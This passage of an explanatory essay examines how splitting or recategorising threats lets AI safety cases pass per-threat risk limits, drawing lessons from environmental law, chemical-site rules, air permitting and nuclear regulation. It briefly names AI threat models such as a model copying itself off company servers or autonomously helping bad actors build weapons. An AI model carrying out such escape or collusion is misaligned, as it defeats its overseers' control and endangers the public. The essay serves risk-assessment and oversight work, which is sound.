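# Splitting threats so that each one passes its risk limit in AI safety cases

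## How every listed threat can pass while the total risk is too high

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024 researchers have been adapting it to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that state which AI risks a developer tracks and what it does when a threshold is reached. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

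A safety case's objective can be a numerical limit on risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as safe enough when the estimated probability that it causes a catastrophe stays below some threshold, "for example, 0.1%". A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The threshold covers everything the system might do. Nobody can estimate the risk from all of this at once, so the developer breaks "no catastrophe" down into threat models. A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, and by what steps. For example, terrorists might use a chatbot to develop a biological weapon, or a model might copy itself off the company's servers. One threat model may contain several pathways, each a specific route to the harm.

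The result is a list. Each entry, or line, needs a verdict, and the simplest way to reach one is to compare the line with a per-threat limit, the highest risk the developer accepts for a single line. But a limit on each line is not a limit on the total risk, which is the risk from all threats together, including those nobody listed. Two moves can make a failing list pass without reducing the total risk. Splitting means dividing one threat into several lines and judging each separately, whatever the motive. Recategorising means moving a threat to a category where the limit is looser, unused or absent.

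### The arithmetic of splitting

A threat with risk R fails a per-threat limit t if R is greater than t. If the threat is split into n equal entries, each has a risk of R/n and passes once n ≥ R/t. Since n has no upper limit, any risk can be made to pass. For example, a 50% annual chance of catastrophe passes a 0.1% limit if it is split into 500 entries of 0.1% each. A list of n entries permits a total risk of up to n × t, so the permitted total grows with the length of the list, which the developer usually decides. If pathways overlap, so that one catastrophe would count under two entries, the sum of the entries is an upper bound on their combined risk.

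An invented example shows how little cutting it takes. A developer sets a limit of 0.1% a year for each line. It puts the risk that someone uses its model to carry out a biological attack at 0.6% a year, six times the limit, and the threat fails. An analyst then divides the threat by three types of actor and four classes of biological agent:

| Risk per year | Bacteria | Viruses | Toxins | Fungi | All agents |
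|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Organised groups | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| States | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| All actors | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.60% |

Dividing the biological threat by actor alone gives three lines of 0.2% a year, and dividing it by agent alone gives four lines of 0.15%. Every line fails under either division, because the limit is 0.1%. Dividing the threat by both actor and agent gives twelve lines of 0.05%, which all pass. The total risk is still 0.6% a year, and it could double to 1.2% before any line exceeded the limit.

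Splitting a threat has this effect only when the parts are alternatives, like the twelve lines, whose risks add. An analyst can also split a threat into successive steps, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose the 0.6% came from a 10% chance that somebody tries, a 20% chance that the model gives help that matters, and a 30% chance that the attempt then succeeds. Each step's probability is far above 0.1%, so applying that limit to each step separately would not help the developer pass.

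A developer can split risk by time as well as by actor or agent. Clymer and colleagues attach their threshold to a deployment window, the period for which an approval lasts. If a developer sought approval month by month and applied the 0.1% limit to each month, the risk from the biological threat would be about 0.05% a month, and the threat would pass without being divided into smaller threats. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, other things equal, a limit should be stricter the shorter the period it covers.

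Simple addition can itself overstate or understate the total risk. For n parts with an independent chance p each, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for the twelve lines gives 0.598%, close to the plain sum. Clymer and colleagues discuss this formula for a developer running many AI systems side by side and reject it as naive, because a developer who catches one system trying to escape would tighten controls or shut the others down, making later attempts less likely to succeed. Interactions between threats can instead raise the risk above the sum. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability may be harmless alone and dangerous in combination with another. A pathway that runs through two lines can easily be left out of both, and the sum bounds only the risk from pathways that were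 written down.

### Moving a threat to another category

A developer can also make a case pass by changing a threat's category, without adding categories. In a second invented example, a developer sorts its threats into two categories, misuse by people and loss of control over the model, and limits each to a risk of 0.1% a year. The risk is already 0.08% from misuse and 0.02% from loss of control. The developer then identifies a new threat that adds 0.05%, which brings the total to 0.15% whichever category the developer puts it in. The case fails if the developer counts the threat as misuse, because that category rises to 0.13%, but passes if the developer counts it as loss of control, which rises only to 0.07%.

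Some threats belong in both categories. Clymer and colleagues mention AI systems that autonomously collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction. An analyst could reasonably classify this as misuse or as loss of control, and the verdict on the whole model would depend on that seemingly clerical choice. The effect is stronger if the second category has a looser limit, or none.

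### When splitting gains nothing

Splitting a threat doesn't change whether it passes if the new lines must share the original line's limit. In the biological example, the twelve lines would share a limit of 0.1%, or about 0.0083% each. Each line has a risk of 0.05%, which is six times its limit, just as the undivided threat's risk was six times its own limit.

Koessler and colleagues state the condition generally: the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because each finer type of risk is a smaller fraction of the whole. They use rocket launches as an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, limits the expected number of casualties among the public. It used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to debris, toxic release and blast, which permitted a total of 90 in a million. The FAA's *Changing the Collective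 Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. This barely changed the permitted total, but nobody could now raise that total by describing one hazard as two.

A later FAA decision did the opposite and replaced a single limit with two. Test flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket stopped just short of orbit, so the FAA counted each flight as suborbital and applied one limit of 100 in a million to launch and reentry together. SpaceX petitioned for a separate limit for each phase, and the FAA agreed in July 2024. The FAA made this split openly, publishing its reasons and capping the total. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets the limit for the whole flight at 200 in a million, which is n × t with n equal to two.

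The FAA's reasons bear on when two lines deserve two limits. In 2016 it had kept a single limit for suborbital flights on the ground that nothing intervenes between launch and reentry. A vehicle in orbit gets a health check before reentry, but a near-orbital flight does not, so the FAA justified the waiver by comparing the flight with a fully orbital mission. That mission would have had two limits anyway, and would have added the danger of a failed vehicle falling at random. The agency estimated that danger, for Starship at that stage, at 40 to 50 times the limit. Even if one accepts that argument, the waiver doubled the permitted risk of a near-orbital flight.

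Some recent proposals for AI divide a total risk limit among the threats from the start. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) does this for an automatic emergency braking system in cars. It divides a total failure probability of one in a billion per hour of operation among the ways the system can fail. Each failure mode gets a budget, weighted by how often the car meets the relevant conditions, and the weighted budgets may not add up to more than the total. An engineer who splits one failure mode into two therefore has to split its budget as well.

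*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme with budgets for an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, adds two cautions. First, the risks of the parts may not add up exactly to the risk of the whole system, and any shortfall must also fit within the total budget. Second, an acceptable total can hide one component that is far over its share if another has used little of its own. The FAA's merged limit allows this. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from toxic release or blast would have failed before 2016 but would pass now. A limit on the total therefore does not make individual limits redundant. For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act requires both the remaining risk from "each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" to be acceptable, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues.

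### Why words hide the gain

Most real threat lists contain no percentages to add. Murray and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but not for the resulting risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that risk thresholds may be qualitative, that companies often leave their risk tolerance implicit, and that some include basic risk matrices in their frameworks. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity that assigns each threat a cell and a label such as "low".

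Verbal ratings make splitting harder to detect. Adjacent bands on a risk matrix typically differ by a factor of ten, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Suppose "low" means 0.1% to 1% a year and "very low" means 0.01% to 0.1%. The biological threat, at 0.6%, is "low", but each of its twelve lines, rated separately, is "very low". If the lines were given as percentages, a reader could add them up and find the 0.6% again, but twelve "very low" ratings can't be added. Even a reader who knew the bands could conclude only that the total is between 0.12% and 1.2%, which is anywhere from just over the limit to twelve times the limit.

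*Risk assessment process*, a chapter of an occupational-safety textbook, lists the inability to combine or aggregate risks numerically as a drawback of qualitative techniques. The Ministry of Defence similarly says that risk matrices give little help with overall exposure because they take safety issues one at a time. If the bands have no numerical meaning, nobody can check whether "very low" for one actor and one agent means the same as "very low" for the whole threat.

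### Honest analysis, drift and gaming

Dividing a threat is ordinary good practice, so a long list is not suspicious in itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) treats division as a fundamental principle, since even experienced assessors struggle to put a probability on a whole complex scenario. The axes in the biological example are close to the standard ones. Murray and colleagues divide a field of risk by actor, target and vector (the means of attack), and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a published template for cyber safety cases that does much the same. Koessler and colleagues even recommend a form of decomposition to guard against motivated estimates, in which separate assessors take separate steps of a biological attack so that no single person controls the answer. Such decomposition is honest when the estimates are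 combined at the end, as Murray and colleagues do, using simulations that carry the uncertainty through to a figure for the overall risk.

Drift is harder to see, even for the people causing it. As a team learns more about a threat, it may replace one line in the list with three because they need different safeguards, then split one of those into four a year later. Each change improves the analysis. But the per-threat limit was set for the original, shorter list, so the permitted total rises unless someone is responsible for tightening the limit whenever a line is split. The Ministry of Defence guidance acknowledges that there is no single correct level of detail for such a list, so two careful teams can produce very different lists for the same system. People's estimates also change with the amount of detail they see, which can add to the effect of splitting or offset it.

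Someone may also deliberately divide or refile a threat so that it passes. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, because estimating is subjective and a company can use that subjectivity to get the result it wants. The Ministry of Defence says that experts who know the matrix in advance may lean, "consciously or unconsciously", towards ratings that attract less management scrutiny. Both warnings concern the estimates themselves, but splitting is in one way easier because every estimate on the list can be sincere. The safety engineer P. L. Clemens described deceit by finer analysis as a hazard of his own profession.

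The twelve lines look the same in all three cases, so a list is poor evidence of motive. An earlier draft that listed the biological threat as a single line, which failed its limit, would be better evidence. It would still be weak by itself, because a team whose case has just failed has good reason to look at the threat more closely.

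## Environmental law from the 1970s: projects divided to avoid review

Splitting has been a problem in environmental law since the early 1970s. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or license it. The amount of study depends on the harm they expect. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, describes the levels in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). An agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement for a major action that would significantly affect the environment. A shorter environmental assessment is enough if the agency expects no significant effects or can't tell whether there will be any, and some categories of minor action need neither.

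A project that crosses the threshold can still be approved, because NEPA requires agencies to consider harm but not to avoid it. But the full review is slow. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) gives the ordinary limits as two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment.

The developer usually defines the project by applying to build a certain road or pipeline, which the agency then compares with the threshold. A developer who wants to avoid the full statement can apply for one part at a time. US lawyers call this segmentation. The Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, still quotes a definition from a 1992 highway case: to "divide artificially a major Federal action into smaller components" so that some of them escape NEPA. It is hard to decide which divisions are artificial, because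 every large project has parts that must be built in some order.

### Independent utility

Roads are easy to segment because a highway department can build them a few miles at a time. Texas planned an expressway in San Antonio that would cross city parkland. In 1970 the US Secretary of Transportation approved the two ends of the road, which stopped at the edges of the parkland, and left the middle for further study. Nobody had written an environmental statement for any of it. The Fifth Circuit halted the work in 1971, reasoning that once both ends reached the parkland, the middle would be almost inevitable and a study of alternatives would come too late to matter.

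The Federal Highway Administration later put a test for such cases into its own rules. A stretch of road can have its own review if it meets three conditions:

- It connects logical end points and is long enough for a broad look at environmental effects.
- It has "independent utility", which means that it would be usable, and a reasonable use of money, even if nobody improved any other road in the area.
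- Building it doesn't restrict the alternatives for other foreseeable roads.

The San Antonio segments do badly on all three. An expressway has no obvious reason to end at the edge of a park. The two stubs might have carried some local traffic, but hardly enough to justify the expense. Their position largely fixed the route of the middle section.

The test didn't save the parkland, though. Splitting the project had failed to avoid review, but in 1973 Congress let Texas give up federal money for it, which took it outside NEPA. The expressway opened in 1978.

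Courts have also used independent utility to clear projects. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, refused to require a joint review of Maryland's widening of Interstate 270 and other roadworks planned nearby, because the widening would serve a significant purpose even if the other work never happened. The court reasoned that every road in a network makes the others more useful, so if mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no agency could review a road alone.

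### The 1978 rules

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued rules that bound all federal agencies. Agencies had to cover "connected actions" in one environmental impact statement. Actions were connected if they automatically triggered others, couldn't go ahead unless others did, or depended on a larger action for their justification. Agencies also had to consider "cumulative actions" together, meaning proposals whose combined effects would be significant, even if they didn't depend on each other. For example, two mines may each make sense alone but drain into the same river. Nor could an agency avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts".

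The D.C. Circuit set out a practical test for connected actions in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses gas pipelines, had reviewed one of four upgrades to the same part of a pipeline separately from the other three. The court considered how much the upgrades depended on each other physically and functionally and how much they overlapped in time, and found that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review.

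The duty to consider cumulative effects applied even when an agency had divided a project for a legitimate reason. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* (Danko, Hernandez and Wagner) describes a Forest Service plan to log and thin woodland in Washington State. A wildfire burned part of the area in 2021, so the Service moved the affected land into a separate project and shrank the original by 69%. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, accepted most of the Service's analysis but held that the Service still had to examine the combined effects of the two projects.

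### Repeal and the Seven County decision

The 1978 rules rested on a presidential order of 1977, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. It withdrew all its NEPA rules, including the ban on breaking an action into small parts. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025 and was made final in January 2026. Kranz and Perls report that the council also told agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative effects when they rewrote their own rules. In February 2026 the Interior Department dropped its requirement to analyse such effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

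The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The board's impact statement noted the likely effects of the extra drilling and refining but didn't analyse them fully. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, partly for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. The case was not strictly about segmentation, but the Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, particularly projects that it has no power over and that third parties would build. It also held that courts must defer to the agency on where one project ends and another begins, as long as the agency draws a reasonable and "manageable line".

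Some of the doctrine formally survives. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term*, the decision allows joint analysis of projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place" and form a single project within the agency's authority. The Court also did not overrule *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), which requires an agency to consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and have a combined effect on a region. But Kranz and Perls think the decision may make it harder to tell a separate project from an unlawful segment.

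A pipeline case from October 2025 suggests that it has. The owner of a gas pipeline in the Pacific Northwest spent $251 million replacing old compressors, the machines that push gas along the pipe. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treated the replacements as maintenance, exempt from further environmental review. The owner applied separately to expand the pipeline's capacity, and FERC left the compressors out of its review of the expansion. Spencer Fane's *A Fifth Circuit Showdown Over Pipeline Expansion* describes both as parts of one plan, GTN Xpress. A footnote to the opinion (in FindLaw's copy) mentions a document that referred to a "Phase I" and a "Phase II".

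An environmental group argued that FERC had not denied that the two phases were interdependent. The Fifth Circuit replied, "True enough," but ruled for FERC. The court acknowledged that others had looked at interdependence and overlap in time, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2014, but it read *Seven County* as a warning against that approach when an agency has drawn a manageable line. It assumed that FERC still had a duty to consider connected actions after the repeal only because nobody in the case had argued otherwise.

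Danko and colleagues count 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. Four involved claims that the agency had left out a connected action, and all four claims failed. In two of them, FERC had no authority over the omitted action, so they are weak evidence of how courts will treat an agency that approves both actions. The pipeline case is better evidence, and the agency won it. In *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found the same deference across the courts, including a 2026 ruling that the Forest Service could leave a housing development out of its review of a mine.

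In the United States, the rule against segmentation now depends heavily on whether agencies are willing to apply it to themselves. Some, including the highway agency, had written it into their regulations, but many agencies rewrote those regulations in the summer of 2025.

### Piecemealing in California

California has its own environmental review statute for state and local bodies, and its courts call the problem piecemealing. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court warned against "chopping a large project into many little ones". The main test for piecemealing comes from *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988).

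The university wanted to move pharmacy research laboratories into a building of about 354,000 square feet in a residential part of San Francisco. A state agency was renting most of the building, so the university could use only about 100,000 square feet at first. Its environmental report analysed only that part, although it mentioned that the university would occupy the rest when it became available. The university argued that it had not yet decided exactly how to use the remaining space.

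The court ruled against the university. It held that an environmental report must cover a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project and would probably change the scope or nature of that project or its environmental effects. Both conditions held for the building, which the university already planned to fill.

The independent utility test might well have led to the opposite result, since 100,000 square feet of laboratories are useful whether or not more follow. The Californian test covers this case because it depends on what the developer is likely to do next, and the university's own report was the best evidence of that. The Californian test also has limits. In *Banning Ranch Conservancy v. City of Newport Beach* (2012), an appeals court allowed separate reviews for a city park and a proposed housing development next to it, explaining that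 projects can be reviewed separately if they have different proponents, serve different purposes or can go ahead independently.

### Ireland's bogs

The European Community's 1985 directive on environmental impact assessment had two lists of projects. Member states always had to assess projects on the first list. For projects on the second, which included peat extraction and planting new forest, they could set thresholds for assessment, as long as any project likely to have significant effects was still assessed. Ireland set thresholds by area alone for peat extraction (50 hectares), new forest (70 hectares, down from 200 before 1996) and land reclamation (100 hectares). A stone or gravel quarry needed an assessment if it covered at least 5 hectares, or if it was smaller but the local authority thought it was likely to have significant effects. The European Commission, which enforces EU law,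 took Ireland to court in 1996.

The forest rule already partly prevented splitting, because it counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. It did not count land that a neighbour had planted. One of the Commission's examples was Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares. Under the rule, thirty developers with 70 hectares each could have planted all of it without an assessment. Ireland replied that only a very small area there had actually been planted.

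The evidence of real loss was stronger for peat. Extraction means draining the bog, which dries out the plants that form the peat, and the Commission described the damage as irreversible. At least 49 companies were producing peat, and new machinery had changed the economics of small sites. Yet no peat project in Ireland had ever been assessed, which Ireland didn't deny. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. By 1996, when somebody raised the question of an assessment, the site had grown past 50 hectares.

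Land reclamation was the clearest case of damage done through many small projects. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare known for its plants and archaeology, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites. They covered 256 hectares, an average of just over 4 hectares each, while the threshold for review was 100 hectares. Bulldozers had levelled the limestone, and old field systems and holy wells had disappeared.

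Ireland had a serious defence. It argued that the Commission had shown the thresholds could be abused but had not proved that anyone had abused them. The Burren sites made up less than 1% of the Burren. The directive had not required states to take account of the cumulation of projects until it was amended in 1997. And the 50-hectare threshold was meant to protect rural families who cut turf for their own use, because an assessment would cost too much relative to the return from a small plot.

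The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) rejected most of Ireland's arguments. The Commission did not need to prove abuse, because the Irish rules were defective as written and the directive aimed to prevent damage. States could use thresholds to help decide which projects needed an assessment, but not to exempt a whole class of projects in advance unless all the exempted projects, "when viewed as a whole", were unlikely to have significant effects. A state would exceed its discretion if it set only a size limit and did nothing to stop developers from splitting projects to avoid it. Ireland had done so for peat, new forest and land reclamation. The Commission lost on sheep farming because it had not shown that Irish grazing was a "project".

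A US court starts with two or more pieces and decides whether they belong together, whereas the European court started with the threshold and considered all the projects it exempted from review. The 59 Burren sites may have been unrelated, and a farmer who cleared 4 hectares had not divided anything. The sites would probably have passed a test of independent utility, but the court still rejected the Irish threshold.

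Peat cutting continued after the European Commission won the case. Ireland lowered the thresholds for peat and forestry after the judgment, according to Land Portal, a database of land law. The Irish parliament's *Written Answers* (2003) record that the Commission then decided to take Ireland back to court to enforce the ruling. In June 2026 the Commission referred Ireland to the court again, this time because significant peat cutting was continuing without assessment, "especially in relation to sites below 50 hectares".

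Ireland had fixed the wording of its rules, but the old threshold survived in how they were enforced. The Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the national environment agency had acted against private commercial sites larger than 50 hectares. The agency passed files on 38 smaller sites to seven local authorities in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026). The Commission found that local authorities were not enforcing the rules.

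A later case combined splitting with a change of category. Spain built a railway section of about 13 kilometres on its Mediterranean coast without an assessment. The directive required an assessment for every long-distance railway line, but Spain argued that such a short section between neighbouring towns wasn't long-distance. In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, 2004) the court considered the longer line that the section belonged to. It said that accepting Spain's argument would let authorities exempt any long-distance line by dividing it into sections too short to count as long-distance.

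### When projects really are separate

Reliable figures on how often developers split projects are hard to find because, as the Commission said in the Irish case, it is difficult to produce concrete evidence about projects below a threshold. Court statistics are a poor substitute because they omit divisions that went unnoticed or that nobody had the means to challenge, and they include complaints about projects that really were separate.

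Developers have fair objections to joint review. A highway department can't review every road that might connect to the one it is building, and the details of later phases are often guesswork. Joint review can also delay a finished proposal until an unfinished one is ready. In the pipeline case, the Fifth Circuit thought it reasonable for FERC not to review facilities a second time when FERC had already decided that they would have no significant effects. Supporters of the 2025 repeal told the council that opponents of development had used NEPA to stifle important infrastructure.

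Avoiding delay is a weaker argument for separate review than it sounds. Kranz and Perls cite research finding that NEPA rarely delays a project significantly, and that when it does, the cause is often understaffed agencies and inconsistent, overlapping standards. They also criticise the Supreme Court for assuming, without evidence, that other agencies would study the drilling and refining that the railway board had left out. If each agency makes that assumption about the others, none of them may review the combined effects.

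### What the tests examine

The tests draw on four kinds of evidence: purpose, dependence, timing and common control. A court can assess all of them without deciding whether anyone meant to evade review. Each has a weakness that a developer could exploit, intentionally or not.

Purpose is the easiest criterion to manipulate, because developers describe their own projects. The Fifth Circuit noted that under NEPA the applicant, not the agency, defines the project's goals. A company can describe one plan as maintenance plus expansion, giving each half a respectable purpose.

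Timing and common control are easier to check, but the result depends on where the limits are set. Ireland's forest rule counted only planting from the previous three years by or for the same applicant. A developer could avoid review by waiting until the fourth year to plant more, and a group of developers could avoid it by planting side by side.

Dependence is harder to fake, since engineers can usually tell whether one piece works without the other. But testing for it shows whether each piece is useful alone, whereas the concern is harm. Two projects can be independent as investments and still damage the same bog. The twelve lines of the biological example would also pass a test of independent utility, because a lone individual working with bacteria doesn't need a state working with viruses, even though the risks of all twelve add up.

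## Rules that add the pieces together: chemical sites, air pollution and nuclear plants from the 1980s

The courts in the NEPA cases had to decide whether the pieces of a project belonged together. Some regulators have instead written aggregation rules, which require separate pieces to be counted together before comparing them with a limit. EU law adds up the dangerous chemicals on a site, US air-pollution permitting treats related changes and facilities as one, and the US nuclear regulator asks each plant to track the risk its changes add.

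### Chemical sites: adding fractions of a limit

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso spread dioxin over the surrounding area. The European Community adopted a directive on major industrial accidents in 1982. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is usually called Seveso III. It sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for most dangerous substances or categories of substances. A site that reaches the lower threshold must notify the authorities and write an accident-prevention policy. A site that reaches the higher one must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

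If the directive had only these thresholds, a company could hold a dozen chemicals, each just under its own limit, and owe nothing. A summation rule closes this gap. When no single substance reaches its threshold, the directive still covers the site if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the quantity of a substance on the site and each Q is the threshold for that substance.

Suppose a warehouse holds 210 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate, which has a lower threshold of 350 tonnes, and 750 tonnes of crystalline potassium nitrate, which has a lower threshold of 1,250 tonnes. Each is at 60% of its threshold, so neither alone would bring the warehouse under the directive. Together they give 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the lower set of duties applies. Spreading the ammonium nitrate over ten sheds would not change the total, because ten fractions of 0.06 still add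 up to 0.6.

The fractions also make it possible to add different chemicals together. Adding tonnes would mean little, because a tonne of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. Measured against their thresholds, 350 tonnes of the first substance count as much as 1,250 tonnes of the second.

Recategorising is still possible in principle. Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate has a lower threshold of 1,250 tonnes. If the warehouse could list its 210 tonnes as fertiliser, their fraction would fall from 0.6 to about 0.17 and the sum to 0.77, and the directive would no longer apply. The directive makes this hard because it defines the grades largely by chemical composition and technical standards. Fertiliser that fails a detonation test has a threshold of 10 tonnes.

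The directive leaves a bigger gap by running the sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards (such as fire and explosion) and environmental hazards. It applies if any one of the three sums reaches 1, so a site could score 0.9 on all three and not be covered. There is a case for keeping the sums apart, since a poisoned river and an explosion are different harms, but a site with three sums of 0.9 is not obviously safer than a site with one sum of exactly 1.

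The directive does stop an operator from choosing which sum a substance belongs to. A substance with several kinds of hazard counts in every sum that applies to it, at the strictest threshold within each. In the invented AI example, a new threat could count as either misuse or loss of control. Under the same rule, it would count as both, and the case would fail on misuse.

An operator can ignore a substance present in amounts of up to 2% of its threshold, as long as it is stored where it couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For technical-grade ammonium nitrate, 2% of the lower threshold is 7 tonnes. The *Seveso II Directive Questions and Answers* (2008), guidance on the previous directive, allowed operators to apply this exception to one location even if they kept more of the same substance elsewhere on the site. The current directive has kept the relevant wording. Taken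 literally, the guidance would let an operator ignore fifty isolated stores of 7 tonnes each, which together reach the full threshold. Few sites have room for fifty stores that can't affect one another, so the location condition probably matters more here than the percentage.

An operator can't get under the thresholds by dividing one site into two with a fence, because the thresholds apply to each "establishment". The directive defines this as the whole location under an operator's control, including shared infrastructure, however many installations it contains.

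Dividing control between companies is more promising. If one company owned the ammonium nitrate and an independent company next door owned the potassium nitrate, each would have a sum of 0.6. The directive recognises that neighbouring establishments can make each other's accidents more likely or more severe, but it counts only locations that reach the lower tier as establishments. Two neighbours that both stay below that tier are therefore outside the directive, even if a fire at one would spread to the other.

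### Air pollution: merging related pieces

Under the US Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a large factory needs a permit before it makes a change that would significantly increase its emissions. States issue most of the permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the programme. A permit often requires expensive pollution controls. For nitrogen oxides, a significant increase is 40 tons a year, so a factory planning two changes that would each add 30 tons a year has a reason to call them separate projects.

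The EPA first decides which changes make up one project, then adds their emissions. According to EPA's *Final Action* (2018), the main purpose is to prevent companies from avoiding review through an "artificial separation" of activities that are reasonably seen as one project. The agency combines changes if they are "substantially related", meaning connected technically or economically. Two changes that could each work alone may still qualify if one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Changes to two production lines that share no equipment would usually be counted separately, even though both add to the same factory's pollution.

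This test is similar to the independent utility test for roads but covers somewhat more cases, because a change that is useful by itself can still be substantially related to another. The EPA published the test in January 2009, suspended it while reconsidering it, and brought it into effect in November 2018.

The EPA's project aggregation policy is weak when changes are spread over time. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Completes Reconsideration of “Project Aggregation” Final Action* lists a presumption that activities more than three years apart are not substantially related. A regulator can rebut it, for example with a company plan that covers both changes. This makes the presumption better than Ireland's three-year forest rule, which had a fixed cut-off, but the regulator has to find the plan.

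A company may also want to merge changes that the EPA would keep apart. Suppose one change adds 50 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and another removes 20. The first alone exceeds the 40-ton limit, but as a single project they add only 30. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *EPA Announces Adjacent Under Clean Air Act Now Limited to Physical Proximity*, the EPA began in March 2018 to allow companies to count reductions from the same project at the first step of the calculation. The substantially related test was written to combine changes that a company had separated. Mondaq's *EPA Re-Finalizes Clarification on When Two Projects Must Become One* reports that the EPA postponed deciding when a company must treat an apparently single activity as two projects.

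#### When two facilities count as one

The same problem arises with whole facilities. Two neighbouring plants may each emit too little to count as a "major" source, the category with the heaviest duties, but exceed the threshold together. Williams Mullen's *Time to Make a Change*, another law firm's guide, lists three conditions for treating them as one source: they belong to the same industrial group, they are on the same or adjacent land, and the same person or company controls them. The EPA has ruled on such questions since at least 1980, when it considered whether two independent facilities on adjacent land with the same owners could be one source.

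Companies dispute the condition of common control most readily, because contracts can make one facility depend heavily on another without common ownership. The EPA used to weigh many factors case by case, including how far one facility depended on the other. It changed its approach in April 2018 in a dispute over the Keystone landfill in Pennsylvania. Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from the landfill, argued that the two facilities should count separately. In a letter to the state regulator, EPA (2018) agreed that the regulator could treat them as separate. Common control would now depend on whether one company has the power to dictate decisions by the other that affect whether it is subject to air-pollution rules or complies with them.

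The new test is clearer than the old list of factors, and it is reasonable that a company shouldn't have to answer for a neighbour's emissions it can't control. But companies can also plan around the new test more easily. Morrison (2018), writing for the law firm Miller Nash, told companies that joint ventures and "sister" operations might now count as separate sources and avoid several sets of requirements. NACAA (2018), the association of state and local regulators, asked whether the test might encourage companies to arrange ownership to avoid review.

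Others soon wanted to know how far the change went. Wisconsin's regulator had concluded that a landfill and the energy company on its site were under common control, and in July 2018 it asked whether the EPA agreed. Eastman Chemical asked the agency to reconsider earlier decisions under the Meadowbrook test, according to EPA's list of rulings. These requests show that the definition of control can decide whether emissions are added together before anyone measures them, though they don't show that anyone restructured a company to avoid a permit.

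### Nuclear plants: tracking changes over time

Nuclear plant operators make repeated changes over a plant's life, such as testing a valve less often or keeping a backup pump out of service for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve many of these changes, and since 1998 its Regulatory Guide 1.174 has provided guidance on using risk estimates in those decisions. The current version is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

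The guide's main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. Analysts calculate it by modelling the sequences of failures that could lead to such damage and adding their frequencies. The guide then sorts a proposed change by how much it would increase the result:

| Increase in core-damage frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
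|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
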